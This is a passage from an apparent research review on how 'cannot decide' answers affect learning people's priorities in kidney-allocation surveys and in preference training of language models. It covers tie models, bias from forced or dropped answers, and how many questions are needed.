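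The Dom model, which represents conflict, was not the best fit for anyone in the coin group. This does not mean that conflict is rare, because Dom considers only each option's worst feature. The survey did not test the kind of model Flanigan and Si propose, which adds up all the evidence on each side.

The fitted weights were similar in both groups and across all the models. People generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents. Allowing the coin therefore did not change which features people cared about or the direction of their preferences. Smaller changes in the weights would be hard to detect because the groups contained different people, with only 20 training answers each.

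The researchers also fitted models to whole groups to predict how a random member would answer. With training data from 100 people in the coin group, a neural network was the most accurate, at 46%, compared with 42% for a single Min-δ model. With data from only 20 people, the network fell to 21%, while Max-U and a mixture of two indecision models both reached 42%. A committee of a few experts would be closer to this smaller setting, where simple models did clearly better.

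Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave similar kidney questions to nine language models. In forced choices, they sampled each model 60 times on 14 questions. Between 0.2% and 6% of a model's answers differed from its own majority answer, whereas 17% of human answers differed from the human majority. When the researchers added a coin flip or a similar option, the models rarely used it. Training on a small number of human decisions made undecided answers more common, but the models still did not fully reproduce when people hesitate. Repeated samples from one model are not equivalent to answers from different people, so the gap in forced choices partly reflects disagreement among people rather than indecision. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

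### Signs of difficulty when people must choose

People also show hesitation in studies that offer no undecided answer. Flanigan and Si looked for it in transcripts of the kidney interviews mentioned earlier, in which 20 participants each talked through three choices. They coded the transcripts by hand and with a language model, using five markers:

- statements that the choice is difficult
- self-correction or a change of mind
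- extended weighing of both options
- long hedging before an answer
- discomfort at having to choose

Eighteen of the 20 participants showed signs of hesitation on at least one question, and eight did so on at least two of the three. Between 26 and 34 of the 60 choices therefore showed some sign of hesitation.

These figures probably overstate how many people were unable to decide. "I think maybe" is an ordinary way to begin an answer, and someone who carefully weighs both patients may end up with a firm opinion. Still, the markers show that people can vote for one patient while having considerable doubt. Flanigan and Si also cite experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, where harming some people would save others. Many participants in those experiments reported feeling conflicted as they made each judgment.

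*Moral Change or Noise?* asked participants the same questions repeatedly. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks departed from their own more frequent answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. More than 1,400 people had started the study, so those who remained may have been unusually conscientious.

People were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight features. They were less consistent when each patient was better on two features and the other four were equal, or when each was better on four. Answers were also less stable when a participant's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, and among participants who took longer to answer.

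Boerstler and colleagues found much the same with fewer people. In their larger study, only 5 of 52 participants always gave the same answers to the repeated questions. On the three questions that divided participants, people took an average of 9 to 10 seconds when they gave their usual answer and 11 to 14 seconds when they gave a different one, so rushing probably didn't cause most of the changes. Misclicks are also an unlikely cause, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

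In that study, the number of differences between the patients did not seem to have much effect on how stable the answers were. In one repeated pair, the patients differed on all five features, but four of them favoured the same patient, and answers were 99% stable. In the three divisive pairs, the patients also differed on all five features, but the advantages were more evenly balanced, and answers were 86 to 88% stable. People can apparently handle many differences easily if most of them favour the same patient.

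If someone answered a question 20 times by flipping a coin, one answer would come up more often by chance, and they would give the other about 41% of the time. The average rate for the three divisive questions was 12 to 14%, which is what we would see if about a third of participants flipped a coin every time and the rest never changed their answer. More realistically, many people lean one way and sometimes waver.

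None of this proves that the people who wavered would have chosen an undecided answer. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts unstable answers to close questions, and slower answers fit either explanation. A researcher could test this by asking people the same question several times as a forced choice, then once with a coin flip allowed. If wavering reflects indecision, the people who changed their answers most often should be the most likely to choose the coin flip.

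Whatever its cause, instability makes a person's choices harder to predict. *Moral Change or Noise?* compared participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable with those for whom both were stable. Individual Bradley–Terry models based on neural networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group.

*Indecision Modeling* cites a 1992 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who attributed deferred decisions to conflict. On their account, people have trouble deciding when neither option is better in every way. This fits the less stable answers to balanced kidney questions. It does not fit the case of the two drinkers, where one patient is better on the only feature that differs and most people still prefer to flip a coin.

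### The case for forcing a choice

People who give an undecided answer may still have a preference. Picking a patient requires comparing the features and accepting an uncomfortable trade-off, and people can avoid both by flipping a coin. Jon Krosnick and colleagues raised this concern in 2002 about "no opinion" options in surveys, which may invite people to avoid working out what they think. If so, researchers who offer such an option miss real preferences.

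The first kidney survey suggests that low effort is not the main reason for the coin flips. The number of people who chose a flip ranged from 7 of 62 on one question to 35 on another, so people were responding to the patients they saw. Because only 7 people chose a flip on one question, at most 7 could have done so on every question, and they would account for no more than 105 of the 275 flips.

If people flipped the coin because they were tired, they should have flipped it more often towards the end. The coin accounted for 29% of answers to the first five questions, 33% to the next five and 27% to the last five. But the questions differed, and 15 questions may be too few to tire anyone. These numbers also don't rule out a subtler kind of low effort, in which people make easy comparisons and use the coin to skip hard ones.

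In the second survey, participants failed an attention check only by giving the kidney to a patient who had already died, so someone who answered "flip a coin" to everything would have passed. The researchers excluded 12% of the coin group and 14% of the forced group, but these similar rates are weak evidence that the coin did not attract careless participants.

Random clicking was also harder to detect in the coin group. A random answer picks the dead patient a third of the time with three options and half of the time with two. About 30% of random clickers would pass all three checks with the coin, compared with about 13% without it. A better check would also count a coin flip between a living patient and a dead one as a failure.

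Forced questions do not guarantee effort either. A tired person can pick the younger patient every time and ignore everything else, which is harder to notice than random answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports that many participants whose answers were stable relied on fewer features in later sessions. The paper suggests that they may have been tired, or may have settled on what mattered to them.

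A stronger argument for forcing a choice is that it recovers information. A split of 71 to 29 among hesitant people is far from random, and a researcher who offers only a coin flip never sees it. This matters most when the decision rule must always select a patient and cannot use a lottery, because even a weak preference is then a reason to select one patient over the other.

Forcing a choice hides the difference between a weak preference and a firm one. On question 10, 90% of the forced votes went to the same patient, but most people in the coin group preferred to leave the choice to chance. A hospital that saw only the forced votes could believe it had strong public support for a rule that many people would find arbitrary.

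Marketing and health researchers sometimes avoid this trade-off with a two-stage question. The person picks one of the two options and then says whether they would decline to choose if they could. In the kidney example, they would pick patient A or B and then say whether they would prefer to flip a coin. The researcher gets a forced choice from everyone and learns which choices people would rather not have made.

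The format takes longer, and the order of the two stages could affect the answers. Someone who has just picked A may be reluctant to admit that they would have preferred a coin flip, and someone who has already chosen the coin flip may put little thought into the follow-up. A researcher could check for this by varying the order between participants. Having both answers from the same person would also let the researcher measure how undecided people choose when forced to, instead of inferring it from two separate groups.

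## How forced and discarded answers change the learned weights

Forcing undecided people to choose can change the learned weights, because their answers may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Discarding "cannot decide" answers can also change the weights, because the remaining answers are an unrepresentative sample. Both effects can occur even when every priority is separable, as this section assumes.

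### Flipping a mental coin

In the earlier example, patient A would gain 18 years and has one dependent, while patient B would gain 8 years and has four. For a person with a weight of 0.6 on years and β = 10, Bradley–Terry predicts that they pick A 65% of the time. But with both of Flanigan and Si's thresholds at 0.25, this person is conflicted. If they then choose at random, they pick A 50% of the time.

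A 50% share means the two options have equal scores, so a researcher who sees only this question estimates w, the weight on years, as the cut-off value, 0.545, instead of 0.6.

A second question can partly correct the mistake. Between C (14 years, no dependents) and D (6 years, four dependents), the same person's weights favour D, and Bradley–Terry predicts D 69% of the time. The person is conflicted here too, so the coin again gives 50%. Taken alone, this answer implies a weight of 0.667. Maximum likelihood combines the two questions by finding the w for which

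sum over questions of (a + b) × (observed share − predicted share) = 0

Here, a is one patient's lead on years, b is the other's lead on dependents, and both shares are for the patient with more years to gain. The solution is about 0.61, where the model predicts shares of 67% for A and 34% for C. The errors nearly cancel because the coin flips hid a lean towards years in one question and towards dependents in the other.

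The remaining effect looks like extra noise. Suppose the researcher adds equally many answers to two questions that the person can decide. The first is A against G, where the person picks A 94% of the time. In the second, one patient would gain two more years and the other has four more dependents, and the person picks the patient with more dependents 93% of the time. If the researcher fits β along with the weights, β falls from 10 to about 8 and the weight on years stays at about 0.61.

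A researcher who fixes β in advance cannot explain coin flips by lowering it, and people flip coins even when the choice is not close. Suppose two patients have the same number of dependents, but one would gain 8 more years. The valence is 0.24, just below the threshold, so the person choosing is indifferent and flips a coin. With β fixed at 10, Bradley–Terry predicts that the person will choose the patient with more to gain 92% of the time, and only a weight of zero on years can explain the observed 50%.

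### Following the top priority or one's own likeness

Some people may settle a conflict by the priority they care about most. In Flanigan and Si's version, the person goes through their priorities from highest weight to lowest and follows the first one that would be decisive on its own. Flanigan and Si call this habit lexicographic, after the way dictionaries sort words by the first letter, then the second.

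Between A and B, the person compares years first, and the 10-year difference is large enough to decide the choice, so they always pick A. Comparing years first can also reverse a preference. Patient H would gain 16 years and has no dependents, while patient J would gain 6 years and has five. The person's weights give J a score of 0.58 and H a score of 0.48, so Bradley–Terry predicts that they pick J 73% of the time. But the person is conflicted, looks at years first, and picks H every time. Someone who chose by weighted score without noise would always pick H only if their weight on years were above 0.667, so the researcher overestimates the person's top weight.

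Other respondents may favour the patient who most resembles them. Suppose a respondent has four dependents and would gain 10 years from a transplant. They are much closer to B than to A on both features, so they always pick B when conflicted. The researcher concludes that the weight on years is below 0.545. More generally, a respondent who is high on some feature will tend to pick patients who are also high on it, and the researcher will wrongly infer that the respondent gives that feature more weight than they do.

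This habit may be harder to correct in a group than coin flipping. Coin flips average out over many people, but if most respondents have children and many patients do not, the respondents all lean the same way.

### How large the errors are in simulation

Flanigan and Si simulated all three habits. Each simulated person had five priorities, one for each of five features. They drew 40 sets of true weights at random, most of them concentrated on one or two priorities. When the model classed a person as indifferent or conflicted, the person followed the habit being simulated. Otherwise, the person answered according to Bradley–Terry. Both thresholds were 0.25, and β was 10.

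The learner assumed throughout that answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. It chose questions with BALD, the information-based method described earlier, and stopped once its estimate had settled. For comparison, the researchers simulated people who followed Bradley–Terry even when undecided, and the learner recovered their weights with negligible error.

With the habits, the weight error was between 14% and 24% of its maximum. The table shows the direction of the errors and their cost:

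| Habit when undecided | Effect on the learned weights | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | No consistent direction | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the top priority | Top weight too high in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favour one's own likeness | Lean towards the respondent's own features in 35 of 40 runs | 2.6% | 39% |

Flanigan and Si measured the lean in the last row by multiplying the error in each weight by the respondent's own value on that feature and adding up the results. The average lean was 0.10. Moving 0.2 of the total weight from a feature where the respondent's value is 0.3 to one where it is 0.8 would produce a lean of that size.

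The coin flips caused errors even though they favoured neither side. The learner held β fixed at 10, so it treated each flip as a fairly reliable answer and could not adjust for answers that were noisier than expected. A learner that also fitted β might handle coin flips better, though probably not the other two habits, which push the weights in a consistent direction.

The percentages depend on the thresholds, which Flanigan and Si chose so that indecision would be common but not dominant. The habits are hypothetical. In the kidney survey with the coin option, hesitant people would have split about 71 to 29 if forced, so not all of them would have chosen at random. But nobody has measured how many people follow their top priority or favour patients like themselves.

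### Why average decisions survive and worst cases do not

Average regret here is the average loss per decision divided by the average gap between the best and worst of five candidates. Flanigan and Si estimated it from 300 random decisions. Worst-case regret is the largest loss on any possible decision divided by the largest possible gap.

Wrong weights mostly change close calls, so the average loss is small. Suppose the person's habit of following the top priority leads the researcher to a weight of 0.667 on years instead of 0.6. If both features vary independently and uniformly, the average loss is only about 0.4% of the average gap. But patients H and J tie under the learned weights, and a slightly larger error would give H the kidney, a loss of 0.10, or 10% of the largest possible gap.

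To find the worst case in general, Flanigan and Si search over every possible difference between two candidates for the largest lead that one can have under the true weights without scoring higher under the learned weights. This search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly.

The size of the worst case depends on which weights are wrong as well as on the total error. Suppose a person has a weight of 0.7 on years, 0.3 on dependents and none on past drinking. The table compares two sets of learned weights:

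| Learned weights (years, dependents, drinking) | Weight error | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the worst case is a patient who would gain 20 more years than the other but has five fewer dependents and the worst possible drinking record. The person's true weights put this patient ahead by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while the learned weights produce a tie. The error is serious because the learned rule penalises the patient for drinking, which the person doesn't care about.

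This helps explain why the coin-flip habit had lower average regret than the top-priority habit but higher worst-case regret. Following the top priority exaggerates a concern that is important to the person, whereas random errors can add weight to one that is not. Flanigan and Si give a similar explanation, and say the top-priority habit distorts the direction of the weights less. That seems to conflict with their finding that average regret closely tracks the angle between the learned and true weights, because coin flipping had lower average regret. The angle alone probably does not determine worst-case regret.

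The average figures are somewhat reassuring for a programme that applies its rule to thousands of ordinary patients, but they are based on the assumption that features vary independently. If patients with many years to gain tend to have few dependents, hard trade-offs will be more common and average regret higher.

Worst-case regret matters more when a single bad decision is serious, or when future cases may differ from the test cases. But it can be too pessimistic, because the worst conceivable pair may combine features that no real patient has. Weight error is the relevant measure for publishing the weights as a description of what people value, and an error of 14 to 24% of the maximum is too large for that purpose.

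### Dropping and splitting undecided answers

A researcher who allows "cannot decide" avoids these habits but must then drop the undecided answers, split them evenly or model them.

In Flanigan and Si's model with noise, the person picks A 32% of the time, B 12% and reports conflict 55%. The true score difference is 0.060 and the true weight on years is 0.60. The next table shows what a researcher would conclude from unlimited answers to this one question.

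| Treatment of undecided answers | Share for A | Inferred score difference | Inferred weight on years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 72% | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| Split them evenly | 60% | 0.040 | 0.58 |
| Fit Davidson's tie model | – | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| Fit the Rao–Kupper tie model | – | 0.060 | 0.60 |

(Splitting gives 60% here, while the coin-flip habit gave 50%. In the simulation of that habit, the person was undecided every time they saw this question. Here noise sometimes tips them into a choice.)

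Dropping "cannot decide" answers exaggerates the difference between the two patients because the remaining answers are a selected sample. The person chooses only when noise pushes the evidence past a threshold, which happens more often in favor of the patient they already favor. Splitting the undecided answers evenly between the patients understates the difference because it assumes that an undecided person has no lean at all.

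In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of picking A over B equal β times the score difference. When the two sides are nearly balanced, dropping "cannot decide" answers multiplies the log-odds by 2θ / (1 + θ), and splitting those answers evenly between A and B multiplies the log-odds by 4θ / (1 + θ)². Here θ is the tie parameter from the Rao–Kupper model, which equals e^(β × τ_κ × valence) in Flanigan and Si's model. For A and B, θ is about 3.9, so dropping stretches the difference by a factor of about 1.6 and splitting shrinks it to about two thirds.

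In Flanigan and Si's model, the stretching grows with the valence, so the same lead looks larger in pairs with more at stake. A lead of 0.06 gives an inferred difference of 0.081 at a valence of 0.30 and 0.095 at a valence of 0.54. A researcher who fits β could ignore the stretching if it were the same for every question, because larger differences everywhere look like less noise, but no single β can correct stretching that varies between pairs.

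Dropping indifferent answers causes a different problem. Flanigan and Si warn that a learner who does this may never reach the correct weights. Suppose a person has a weight of 0.2 on dependents and the valence threshold is 0.25. They are indifferent between any two patients who differ only in dependents, even if one has five and the other none. The researcher discards all these answers, so they can learn about dependents only from pairs that also differ in something else.

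The researcher can fit the weights to all three kinds of answer by using an explicit tie model, so the undecided 55% become evidence about how close the options are. The Rao–Kupper model recovers the true weight in this example, but one fixed θ would not exactly fit questions with different valences.

Davidson's model gives the same estimate as dropping the "cannot decide" answers, because its ties leave the odds between the two options unchanged. If people answered that way, dropping would be harmless and the Rao–Kupper estimate would be wrong. A tie model therefore helps only if it describes indecision reasonably well. In the kidney survey, the forced answers fell between the predictions from dropping and splitting, which suggests that neither shortcut is safe.

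### Ties in training language models

Developers of language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. People comparing two responses often see no clear winner, and many developers train only on clear wins. For example, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses.

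Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, study what happens when people have to pick a winner anyway. They assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited answers of this kind learns, for each pair,

learned strength = s + log((2θ + (1 + θ²) × e^(−s)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ × e^(−s)))

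Here s is the true *preference strength*, the difference between the two responses' rewards, which corresponds to β times the score difference in the kidney example. The second term always has the opposite sign to s, so the model underestimates the strength of every preference. For A and B, s is 0.60 and the formula gives 0.40. This matches the result for splitting in the table above because random picks and half-votes have the same effect on average.

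The error is at most log((1 + θ²) / (2θ)). For θ = 3.9 this limit is about 0.7, which is small relative to a preference strength of 5 but large relative to a strength of 1. Random picks therefore shrink weak preferences by a larger proportion than strong ones.

Liu and colleagues propose a correction for datasets with no recorded ties. At each training step, it calculates the true strength from the current one and removes the difference from the training objective. The correction requires a value for θ, which the researchers had to choose because the data contained no ties. They tested it on more than 160,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

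With θ = 5, a very small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 53% to 60%. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 56% of one AI judge's comparisons and 54% of another's. The researchers left ties out of these win rates, which may have exaggerated the winner's lead in the way described above.

Correcting for ties probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. At θ = 5, the Rao–Kupper model predicts ties in two thirds of comparisons between equal responses. It still predicts ties in about 20% of comparisons with a strength of 2.94, and an earlier analysis of the same dataset put most pairs at or below that strength. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked two language models which pairs were equally good, one marked about 0.5% of them as ties and the other about 2%. The correction may work partly by changing how strongly each pair affects training.

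They also trained directly on these machine-labelled ties. The version with an explicit tie model did better as the share of ties in the training data rose, though this trend was less clear with labels from the model that labelled more pairs as ties. The researchers name the lack of human-labelled ties as the main limitation.

Chen and colleagues added near ties to data that had only clear wins. For each sentence to be translated, they took the two different translations with the closest quality scores and labelled the slightly better one as the winner. Adding near ties labelled with a winner to the training data for ordinary DPO made performance worse in both translation and summarisation. Performance did not drop when they labelled the same pairs as ties and used a Rao–Kupper or Davidson model.

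During training, a win label pushes the winner's reward further above the loser's, even if the two responses are almost equally good, while a tie label pushes the two rewards closer together. With the tie models, near ties also kept the trained model closer to the one it started from, which can prevent training from going too far.

### What later work found

Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly support recording ties, with exceptions. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on AI-generated video, reports that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs clearly different rewards. Adding a tie outcome to the model brought the rewards of tied pairs close together and kept large gaps for clear wins.

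*RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens in simple puzzle environments, using a program's comparisons between pairs of predictions. Dropping the ties or giving each side half a vote made small differences with no consistent direction. This does not contradict the argument about selection, because the program declared a tie only if both predictions had exactly the same error, so dropping ties left all the close calls in the data.

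Standard tie models assume that ties mean near equality, which probably fits people's votes on chatbot answers better than their choices between patients. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. For a typical pair of models, 11.4% of the votes were ties, and ties were more common between models of similar strength (a correlation of −0.575 with the size of the stronger model's lead). In the kidney survey, by contrast, the number of coin flips had almost no correlation with how evenly the forced group was split.

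The same analysis compared dropping ties, splitting them between the two models, and counting them all against one model. When two language models were close, the estimated lead stayed small under every treatment, and it still took thousands of judgments to establish which was better. Allowing ties does not remove the need for a large sample to find which of two nearly equal options people prefer on average.

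Ties can also hide differences between the options. *EditReward* (2025), on AI-edited images, notes that two images with the same overall quality often have opposite strengths, such as when one follows the instruction better and the other looks more realistic. It enters such a pair twice, once with each image as the winner, and reports smoother training and steadier improvement. But if a model gives each image only one score, the two opposite labels act like a split vote and push the scores together. The model would learn that the images are about equally good, but not that each is better in a different way.

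## How undecided answers change the number of questions needed

A researcher who allows "cannot decide" answers and models them correctly may need fewer questions than one who forces a choice. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, about 25 questions with this option achieved what would probably have taken around 1,000 forced choices. Much of that reduction seems to depend on the assumption that people never make mistakes when reporting indifference, which is unlikely to hold for real people.

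### What one answer rules out

In the earlier example, patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B, and B has three more dependents than A. If a person who answers without noise must choose between them, the answer shows whether their weight on years is above or below 0.545.

Now let the person answer "cannot decide", with a conflict threshold of 0.25. They give this answer when the decisiveness is less than a quarter of the valence, the total evidence on both sides:

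|1.1w − 0.6| < 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.1w)

This is true for weights between 0.42 and 0.67.

| Answer | Weights left by a forced choice | Weights left when "cannot decide" is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.42 |
| Cannot decide | – | 0.42 to 0.67 |
| A | 0.55 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 |

A forced answer narrows the weight on years to an interval of width 0.45 or 0.55, while "cannot decide" narrows it to one of width 0.25. Offering "cannot decide" also makes the definite answers more informative. Someone who picks A with that option available must put a weight of at least 0.67 on years, while a forced choice of A shows only that the weight is above 0.545.

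One bit of information is enough to halve the set of possible weights. If all weights are equally likely beforehand, the forced question yields 0.99 bits on average and the question with three answers yields 1.55.

These numbers are close to the maximum. A question with two possible answers yields at most 1 bit, and a question with three yields at most log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. If every forced question already yields a full bit, adding a third answer can therefore reduce the number of questions by at most 37% (1 − 1/1.58). Separate answers for "indifferent" and "conflicted" would raise the maximum to 2 bits per question and the largest possible reduction to 50%.

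A larger saving is possible only if forced answers yield much less than one bit each, which is the case when answers are noisy. As in the earlier halving search, good forced questions soon become near ties, and people answer near ties almost at random. The reliability of each answer then matters more than the number of possible answers.

Noise affects "cannot decide" too. The Fisher information, used earlier to compare forced questions, extends to any number of answers:

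information = sum over answers of (change in the answer's probability per unit of w)² / (the answer's probability)

For the person with a weight of 0.6 on years, β = 10 and a conflict threshold of 0.25, the most informative question compares 20 extra years of life with five extra dependents. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 would take about 105 answers to this question, roughly a quarter fewer than the 140 or so needed with the best forced question.

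These calculations assume that the researcher knows the threshold. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.25, "cannot decide" would leave every weight between 0.34 and 0.74 possible. A researcher who does not know the threshold learns less from the first few undecided answers, but can soon estimate it because the same threshold applies to every question.

### Answers that show how close a choice is

A "cannot decide" answer is useful because it shows that the question lies near the boundary between the two definite answers. Learning theorists have studied this kind of information in classification, where a learner sorts many items into two classes by asking a person about a few of them. Pairwise preference questions have the same form, since the true weights divide all possible pairs of patients into two classes according to whether the person favours the first patient or the second.

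Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, let the learner ask a second type of question: which of two items is closer to the boundary? In the kidney example, the researcher could ask which of two choices was closer. The person's answers to the first two example questions, A over B and D over C, put the weight between 0.545 and 0.667. The score difference was 0.06 in the first question and 0.08 in the second, so the person says that the first was closer. That implies

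1.1w − 0.6 < 0.8 − 1.2w, so w < 0.609

The remaining interval shrinks by almost half, without any new patients.

Such questions can make an exponential difference. Suppose the items are points on a plane and an unknown straight line separates the two classes. With ordinary questions alone, the learner may have to ask about nearly every point in the worst case. Kane and colleagues give a method that avoids this:

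1. Choose 30 unclassified points at random and ask for the class of each.
2. Use closeness questions to find the point nearest the line in each class.
3. Draw the two edges that connect each of these nearest points to its neighbours on the outline of its class. Every point in the wedge between the edges must belong to the same class.
4. Classify all the points in the two wedges and repeat with the rest.

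Each round takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of classifying half of the remaining points. For a million points, about 2,400 questions are therefore enough on average.

With three or more features, the advantage can disappear. Kane and colleagues construct sets of points whose order of closeness is the same for many boundaries, so asking which point is closer doesn't help identify the correct one. The exponential saving returns if each feature takes a limited number of values, or if there are not too many features and no point is too close to the boundary. Kidney data would often meet the first condition, since a patient's number of dependents is a small whole number.

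These results require correct answers. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends the approach to noisy answers. However, one of its guarantees improves on an existing method that doesn't use closeness questions only when one parameter is between 1 and 15/14. It is unclear whether the existing method could provide the same kind of reliability without many more questions.

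A closeness question also differs from an undecided answer because it asks the person to compare two choices with each other. Someone who answers "cannot decide" is comparing one choice with a threshold that the researcher may not know. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies this second situation, using a learner that looks for a boundary on a line by asking someone who can answer wrongly or abstain.

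Suppose the researcher wants to know how many extra years of life would balance three extra dependents. For the person in the example, the true answer is 8. The researcher knows only that it lies between 0 and 12, and does the following:

1. Ask repeatedly about trades of 3, 6 and 9 years.
2. Compare how often the person gives a definite answer to each. If they are definite significantly more often at 3 years than at 6, the tie must be closer to 6 than to 3, so discard everything below 3.
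3. At the same time, keep track of which patient they pick. If they clearly favour the patient with more dependents at 3 years, that is also a reason to discard everything below 3.
4. Continue with the shorter interval as soon as either kind of evidence is strong enough.

The method requires only that the person abstains at least as often on questions closer to a tie as on those farther from it, and that their definite answers are right at least half of the time. It works even when the rates of abstention and error are unknown.

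The number of questions that abstaining saves depends on how steeply the abstention rate rises near the tie. If a person never abstains, but their answers become random in proportion to how close the question is to the tie, finding the tie to within ε takes a number of questions that grows roughly as 1/ε². If a second person never makes a mistake, but abstains more often near the tie at the same rate as the first person's answers become random, the number grows only as 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 questions instead of 10,000. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong answers, which can mislead the learner in a way that abstentions cannot. They also prove that no method could do much better in either case.

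Undecided answers don't reduce the number of questions needed if the abstention rate is constant near the boundary. In one example, the person abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, so the abstentions don't help locate the boundary within that range. The learner must then rely on the noisy definite answers.

Conflict in Flanigan and Si's model is close to this flat case. For patients A and B, with β = 10 and a threshold of 0.25, a person whose weight makes the two patients equal reports conflict 59% of the time, and a person with a weight of 0.6 still reports it 55% of the time. A researcher would need thousands of answers to tell these rates apart, so counting undecided answers is a poor way to find an exact tie. Most of the information is at the edges of the conflict zone, where people switch between "cannot decide" and a definite answer.

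In the kidney survey, coin flips had almost no correlation with evenly split votes. This also gives no support to the assumption that abstentions are a sign of a tie, although each person may still hesitate most when the two options seem nearly equal to them.

### Avoiding hard questions instead

A researcher can also keep forced choices and stay away from questions that people find hard. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* takes this approach. It describes a person by an ideal item, and assumes that they prefer whichever option is closer to that ideal. The noise in each perceived distance grows with the squared distance itself, so the chance of a particular answer depends on

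(difference between the squared distances) / √(sum of their squares)

If the squared distances are 1 and 2, this ratio is 0.45. If they are 10 and 11, it is only 0.07, even though the difference is the same. The model therefore predicts unreliable answers both when the options are nearly identical and when they are very different but both far from what the person wants.

The method places the two options a moderate distance apart, on opposite sides of its current estimate of the ideal, along the direction in which it is most uncertain. The paper notes that richer answers, such as ratings on an ordered scale, can speed up learning but take more mental effort. "Cannot decide" may be an exception, since it can spare people the effort of making a difficult choice.

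Questions that people cannot answer are wasted under forced choice but can be useful if the learner records the indecision. Whether to ask them therefore depends on whether people use "cannot decide" consistently. A researcher who suspects that people choose it for many different reasons should avoid hard questions.

### Learning speed in simulation

Flanigan and Si measured how quickly different learners find a person's weights. The simulated people were of the same kind as in their study of forced-choice habits. Each learner asked 100 questions and used BALD to choose each one from 50 random pairs. The thresholds for indifference and conflict each took the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 25 combinations. They compared five set-ups:

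- *Forced choice.* The person is never undecided and follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.
- *Undecided answers dropped.* The person can be undecided, but the learner discards those answers. Each still counts as one of the 100 questions.
- *One undecided answer.* The person can say "cannot decide", and the learner uses this answer.
- *Two undecided answers.* The person can report indifference and conflict separately.
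- *Unknown thresholds.* The person can again report indifference and conflict separately, but the learner has to estimate both thresholds along with the weights.

Every learner except the one that dropped answers had the correct model of how people respond. The forced-choice learner therefore had ideal conditions, without any of the habits that distorted the weights in the previous section. The table gives results for combinations in which the two thresholds were equal.

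| | Forced choice | Undecided answers dropped | Two undecided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error after 100 questions, thresholds 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.014 |
| Weight error after 100 questions, thresholds 0.6 | – | 0.62 | 0.012 |
| Average regret after 25 questions, thresholds 0.4 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Average regret after 25 questions, thresholds 0.6 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.03% |

With thresholds of 0.4, the learner that allowed two undecided answers needed about 25 questions to bring the weight error below 0.05. With noisy forced choices, the error usually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so reducing it from 0.16 to 0.05 would take about ten times as many answers, or 1,000 questions in total. Allowing undecided answers therefore reduces the number of questions roughly forty-fold, while having two extra answer options could by itself only halve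 it.

This difference matters in practice. Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of questions per person realistic, but many tens or hundreds a burden.

Average regret fell from about 1% to 0.03% of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. This is a large relative improvement in decisions, but many uses could tolerate regret of 1%. The thresholds do not affect a person who is never undecided, so the difference between the forced-choice results of 1.2% and 0.8% shows how much the simulations vary by chance. The difference in worst-case regret was even larger.

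Researchers who want only one good decision can also save questions by stopping early, as in the minimax regret method. In simulations, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026, *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*) found that stopping once the likely loss was below 5% saved 11% to 36% of the additional comparisons.

Dropping undecided answers wasted the questions that produced them and left the kind of unrepresentative sample described in the previous section. The learner that dropped them had no model of indifference or conflict, so it kept choosing questions that people could not answer, and did so more often as the thresholds rose. The learners that used undecided answers chose questions that produced a mixture of definite and undecided answers at most thresholds.

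Forced choice did better than the learners with undecided answers only when indecision was most severe. At an indifference threshold of 0.8, someone who cares about a single priority is indifferent between the two options in 96% of random pairs, so most questions reveal very little. Flanigan and Si consider the forced-choice benchmark least plausible in this situation. The benchmark assumes that people who are undecided about nearly everything would still choose according to Bradley–Terry when forced.

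Even at a threshold of 0.4, the same single-minded person would be indifferent between the two options in 64% of random pairs. In the kidney example, a person with a weight of 0.6 on years would be indifferent between two patients with equally many dependents unless one would gain at least 13 more years of life. People in the kidney survey flipped the coin about 30% of the time. They saw different questions, but this suggests that the simulations with lower thresholds are closer to real behaviour.

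### Where the large saving comes from

Flanigan and Si conclude that indecision contains distinct and useful information. That is true in their model, but the information is unusually good there because noise never affects reports of indifference, only definite answers and reports of conflict.

This brings back the halving search that failed with noisy forced choices. Suppose the learner knows that the indifference threshold is 0.25, and asks about two patients who have the same number of dependents. If one would gain d more on the scale for years, the valence is d × w. The learner can choose d to put the cut-off for w wherever it likes. For the person with a weight of 0.6, the search goes as follows:

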